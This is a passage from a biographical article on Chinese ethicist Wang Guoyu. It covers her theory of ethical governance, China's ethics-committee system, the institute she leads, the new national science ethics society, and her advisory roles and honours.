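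Wang returned to the subject on 19 December 2025 with a talk, "Feasible Pathways for Moral Enhancement in AI", which AI-HSS announced without a summary. The title suggests that she thinks models can develop further than the 2025 paper found they had. She also co-wrote two 2026 papers, with Zhou as first author, on using virtual reality for moral enhancement in people and for presenting thought experiments to students.

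Wang edited *AI Ethics – A Cross-Cultural Dialogue* for Springer with Carl Mitcham, whose "suspicion" she had answered in 2021, and the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann. The book may give a fuller picture of her views, but Fudan University still listed it as in press on 2 June 2026. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues published a report on the risks of superintelligence through Wang's institute and Fudan's centre for AI governance. Wang is not in its writing group, so the report is not evidence of her views.

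### Three levels of governance

Wang's clearest statement of her own position on governance is *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* (2023), which she wrote alone. She submitted it in December 2022, a month after her institute opened. Her starting point is that people use the phrase "ethical governance" (*lunli zhili*) for different things, and she separates three of them:

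- **Governing ethical problems.** Ethics is the object of governance. Authorities deal with violations at the frontier of research.
- **Governing by ethics.** Ethics is the means. Its norms bind researchers and limit what they may do.
- **Governing ethically.** Ethics is a standard for governance itself. Both the process and the purpose have to be responsible, serve human well-being and be morally justifiable.

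For example, in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Investigating and punishing him belongs to the first level. A rule that no one may edit an embryo without approval from an ethics committee belongs to the second. The third would involve asking whether the rule is good and whether its makers listened to the people it affects, such as families with hereditary diseases.

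Chinese policy at the time was mostly about the second level. In its 2022 opinions on the subject, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government put "ethics first" and called for prevention at the source and ethical requirements throughout research and development. Wang's third level adds the possibility that a rule or a committee is ethically wrong even when everyone has followed the procedure.

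The third level may not really be a separate level. The other two are things that authorities do, while the third is a way of judging how well they do them, so it might be better to apply it to both. The Chinese title gives Wang's arrangement some support, since *jingjie* (境界) suggests a degree of attainment, with the highest coming last. The harder problem is that "human well-being" is so broad a standard that two committees could both accept it and still disagree about editing embryos. They would then need something like Grunwald's fair procedures to settle the matter.

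### The case for ethics committees

In *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China* (2024), a two-page article she wrote alone for *Nature Human Behaviour*, Wang explains to an international audience how research ethics developed in China and why ethics review promotes responsible innovation. She leads and sits on ethics committees, so she knows the system well but is not a neutral judge of it.

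The rules had recently become much broader. China's trial measures on ethics review, also translated by CSET, cover research with human participants, including tests, surveys and observational studies. A survey like the one Wang's group published on genetic testing would fall under them. Their stated aims are to prevent ethical risks and promote responsible innovation, which is nearly how Wang words the argument.

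The main argument for review is that a committee sees a study before it starts, when the plan is still easy to change and nobody has been harmed. This also partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, but only for risks that someone can foresee from a research plan. Review is much less suited to a general AI model, because its abilities emerge during training and other people decide later how to use it.

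Ethics committees also need time and expertise. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (2023) is about research that would be unacceptable in one country and moves to another with weaker oversight. The paper says that China's national ethics committee has sub-committees for life sciences, medicine and AI, each with a considerable workload because it covers so many fields. It proposes working groups for particular technologies, and regional committees to train and assess institutions' own committees. If this is right, rules that cover more research could make review worse by giving the same people more to read.

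Wang's team has since helped to build an AI agent for ethics review. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) reports its launch in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Her institute led the project together with her team and two groups of AI researchers at Fudan. The agent's use would conflict with the 2025 paper's view that language models had acquired moral habits but not character if busy committees began to approve whatever it recommended. There is no real conflict if it checks whether an application has a proper consent form and leaves the decision to the committee.

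## Public offices, institutions and honours

Wang runs a research institute, chairs a national committee for a master's degree and has held seats on about ten other bodies, most of them advisory. The power to approve or stop research lies mainly elsewhere. The policy that sets out who holds that power also led to Wang's institute and a national society for the field.

### The March 2022 policy

The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the policy jointly in March 2022. An English version is available as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The science ministry's draft of July 2021 had the title "Guiding Opinions", and CSET's translator notes that plain "Opinions" have less authority. The policy divides the work as follows:

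- **Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies** have the main responsibility. Their own ethics committees review and approve research on people or laboratory animals. An institution without a committee has to use another institution's.
- **Ministries and local authorities** supervise these committees and arrange a second review by experts when research is especially risky. They can stop a project, recover its funding and temporarily bar the person responsible from government-funded research.
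- **The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission** guides and coordinates the system. It also draws up the list of high-risk activities, which researchers have to register.
- **Learned societies and research institutes** study the issues, educate the public and encourage scientists to regulate themselves.

If a Shanghai hospital wants to test a brain implant on patients, its committee decides whether the study may start, and the authorities may ask outside experts to check that decision. Wang's institute or the national society could write a guideline on obtaining the patients' consent, but the policy gives neither a vote on the study.

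CAST, which co-founded the institute and supervises the society, was one of ten bodies that issued the trial measures on ethics review in September 2023, according to the notice from the Ministry of Science and Technology (2023).

### The CAST–Fudan institute

CAST and Fudan opened the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future on 13 November 2022, eight months after the policy came out. The institute's *About* page presents the policy as the reason for its founding. Jin Haiyan chaired the institute's council in November 2025.

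The institute has 8 full-time researchers, 5 postdoctoral fellows, 11 doctoral students and 2 master's students. They work on AI, biomedicine, neurotechnology and what the institute calls the "digitalization of ethics". Wang is also in charge of its postdoctoral programme. Fudan University's personnel office lists Yin Jie and Yang Qingfeng as the programme's other supervisors.

The institute publishes the journal *Technoethics Inquiry* (科技伦理研究), and Wang is its editor-in-chief. The institute is also developing a digital ethics laboratory but gives few details about it. The virtual-reality studies Wang co-wrote in 2026 would suit such a laboratory, but Fudan does not say where the researchers carried them out.

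The institute supports Fudan's master's programme in applied ethics and leads the writing of two national textbooks, *Medical Ethics* and *Introduction to Applied Ethics*. The textbooks may be among its most influential work, since they can reach students at universities where Wang has no post.

The institute's advisory work is mostly about AI. In 2023 it released a handbook on the ethics of AI-assisted medical imaging at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. An apparently internal periodical, *Reference for Policy Decision* (决策参考), has published its recommendations on AI governance and on regulating large language models. The institute also reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology "formally accepted" its ethical guidelines for AI in medical research and clinical practice. It does not explain what this means, and the ministry may have adopted the guidelines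 as policy or just received them as the finished product of a commissioned project.

The claims about "Mirror", the AI agent for ethics review, also come from the institute, which calls it the first of its kind in the world and says that ethics experts strongly endorsed it after trials at Fudan and its affiliated Zhongshan Hospital. The institute does not name the experts or report how often Mirror missed a problem. That figure would be much more useful than the endorsements to a hospital deciding whether to use the agent.

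The institute's partners include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which gives it access to people who build general AI models. The partnership is also a potential conflict of interest, because the institute advises the government on regulating such models.

The foreign partners include universities in Munich, Amsterdam, Delft and Zurich, and the Technical University of Darmstadt. Carl Mitcham and Alfred Nordmann, Wang's co-editors on the forthcoming Springer book, have both been visiting fellows. The institute held a conference with the same title as the book, so the book probably grew out of that conference.

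### The master's degree in applied ethics

China created a professional master's degree in applied ethics in 2022 by adding it under philosophy in the national catalogue of graduate subjects, according to the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu). A professional degree prepares students for a particular kind of work rather than an academic career. Fudan's programme trains people for government, research institutions and technology companies, and had admitted three cohorts by the time the institute described it.

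The degree fits the 2022 policy, which called for more specialists in the ethics of science and technology. Thousands of institutions may need such specialists to run their ethics committees.

Wang chairs the national steering committee for the degree. She held the post by December 2025, but Fudan does not give the date of her appointment or describe the committee's powers. The best guide to those powers is the older committee for engineering degrees, which Tsinghua University (2020) describes as an expert body that gives guidance and advice under the State Council's degrees committee and two ministries. That older committee coordinates teaching nationally, monitors quality, builds links with employers and promotes international exchange. Its methods include surveys, site visits and consultation.

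If the applied ethics committee works in the same way, it cannot open or close a programme on its own. It can still have a lot of influence, especially over a new degree, because universities starting a programme have few established courses to copy. Wang probably has more effect on the field through this post than through any other. In this role she also helps to oversee the quality of a degree that her own university offers, though in a small field it would be hard to find a qualified chair without such a connection.

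### The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics

The 2022 policy called for a national learned society (中国科技伦理学会), which took four years and eight months to set up. In the meantime, a preparatory body used the society's name and held meetings at Fudan. The website of a conference held on 22–23 November 2024 lists this body first among the sponsors, which also included the national societies for ethics, psychology and chemistry. The conference was probably the second China Forum on Ethics of Science and Technology, since the third took place on almost the same dates a year later.

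The third forum, on AI, drew more than 400 people, nearly 300 of them graduate students. The institute's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025) reports that Wang Jinzhan, a senior CAST official, called at the opening ceremony for the society to be founded faster. The delay therefore drew public comment, although nobody explained it.

Wang Guoyu held a public dialogue there with Yuan Zhenguo, an education researcher at East China Normal University, which had recently invited papers with an AI as lead author. They discussed who is responsible for such a paper and what creativity means when people and machines write together. Yuan defended the call for papers as an extreme experiment that would document how people guide an AI through prompts. The institute's account and Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) both report Yuan's arguments in some detail but none of Wang's. Wang also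 gave the closing address, which the institute summarises in *Closing Ceremony of the Third China Science and Technology Ethics Forum* (2025) as thanks and good wishes.

The society was founded on 27 November 2026, when its inaugural meeting opened at Fudan. CAST announced the same day that it and the Ministry of Civil Affairs had approved the registration. The first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University and Wang's co-author on the 2021 paper about the digital world. The secretariat is at Fudan.

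*Science and Technology Daily* (2026) describes the society as a voluntary, non-profit association of researchers and institutions. In Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), Mei says it will connect the natural sciences and engineering with the humanities, work on norms and standards, and provide advice and training. *China Science Daily* (2026) reports that the society also plans to make recommendations on policy and legislation.

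Standards may be the most useful of these. Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar who helped unveil the society's plaque, said at its first annual conference that the field has enough consensus but too little action, because its ethical principles come without concrete measures. A society that brings engineers and philosophers together is well placed to write them. Germany's engineering association did something similar with its 2002 principles. But the Chinese society's standards will presumably be voluntary too, unless a ministry or an ethics committee applies them.

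#### Wang's role in the society

In its December 2025 lecture notice, AI-HSS calls Wang "Executive President" of the preparatory society. The title suggests that she ran much of the preparation, which would fit the meetings at Fudan and her institute's part in organising the third forum. Fudan's June 2026 biography of her does not mention the post.

It is not clear what position, if any, she has now. The founding reports by Xinhua, *Science and Technology Daily* and *China Science Daily* name Mei as president and no other officer, and none mentions Wang. No full list of officers appears to be public as of early December 2026. Given her earlier title and the secretariat's location, she may well be a vice-president or head the secretariat, but a post in a preparatory body does not automatically carry over.

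### Advisory seats

Two Fudan profiles and the AI-HSS notice list Wang's main positions. They give titles but do not describe powers, so the last column of the table is inferred from each body's name and the 2022 policy.

| Body | Wang's position | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| Medical ethics subcommittee of the national ethics commission | Member | Advises on national policy |
| Shanghai Expert Committee on AI Ethics and Governance | Member | Advises the city |
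| China Computer Federation, professional and academic ethics committee | Co-chair | Guides the federation's members |
| Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, Academic Advisory Committee | Member, elected 2024 | Advises the academy |
| CAST committee on science and technology ethics for UN consultative affairs | Vice-chair | Advises on CAST's work with the UN |
| Chinese Society for Cell Biology, ethics working committee | Vice-chair | Guides the society's members |
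| National Natural Science Foundation of China, Supervisory Committee | Member | Oversees the foundation's work |
| International Human Phenome project in Shanghai, ethics committee | Director | Probably reviews the project's research |

The phenome committee is the most likely of these to make binding decisions. A phenome is the full set of a person's measurable traits, from height to blood chemistry, so the project needs detailed data from many volunteers. If the committee reviews studies in the usual way, researchers cannot begin without its approval. The supervisory committee may also have some power, since it oversees a foundation that distributes public money. The foundation has funded two of Wang's projects, but Fudan does not give the dates of her membership, so it is unclear whether she was on the committee at the time.

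Sources disagree about Wang's most senior seat. Fudan University lists her as a member of the medical ethics subcommittee, while AI-HSS lists her as a member of the national commission itself. A central Party committee on reform approved the plan for the commission on 24 July 2019 (China Daily, 2019, *国家科技伦理委员会*), eight months after He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited twins.

Fudan is probably right, since it is Wang's employer and its description is more specific. Someone writing a short lecture notice could easily drop the word "subcommittee". The 2022 policy also refers to the commission's "member institutions", which suggests that at least some members are ministries and other official bodies. A seat on the subcommittee would let Wang contribute to national medical policy, but not vote on the commission's list of high-risk research.

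The AI-HSS notice and Fudan University's undated profile of Wang as dean list her China Computer Federation seat, but the June 2026 biography does not. She may have left the seat by then, or the biography may be selective, since it also omits the phenome committee and her chairmanship of the Shanghai Society for Dialectics of Nature.

Wang is also an "Executive Director" of the national Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature. The title probably translates *changwu lishi* (常务理事), a member of a society's standing council, and does not mean she runs the society. She is deputy editor-in-chief of *Synthetic Biology Journal* and an adviser to the German yearbook *Jahrbuch der Technikphilosophie*. Her editorship of *Technoethics Inquiry* gives her more direct authority than most of her committee seats do, because editors decide what their journals publish.

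### Honours

Wang's best-known title is Distinguished Professor in the Changjiang Scholars Program, which the Ministry of Education started in 1998 to attract and keep leading academics at Chinese universities. This title is probably why AI-HSS calls her a "national-level leading talent", a phrase that Chinese universities use for holders of any of several such titles. She also receives the State Council's special government allowance, a payment to specialists for outstanding contributions to their field. She has won the Baosteel Outstanding Teacher Award for university teaching, given by an education foundation that the steel company set up. Fudan University gives no year for any of the three honours.

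Wang has won provincial and city prizes for her research. Fudan lists a third prize in the ninth Liaoning awards for philosophy and social sciences. AI-HSS lists a second-class prize from the same province and a social sciences award from the city of Dalian. Neither source names the winning works. Wang probably won the prizes while she worked in Dalian, which is in Liaoning.

In 2024, graduating undergraduates at Fudan University chose her as one of the "Best Teachers in My Eyes". In 2025 she received the special prize in the university's teaching achievement awards, normally the grade above first prize. Fudan records her as "first-ranked recipient", meaning that she was listed first on a winning team. It also lists two undated honours for teams she led, a "May Fourth Youth Medal" and the title of "Zhong Yang Style" research team, named after a Fudan botanist who collected seeds in Tibet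 and died in 2017.
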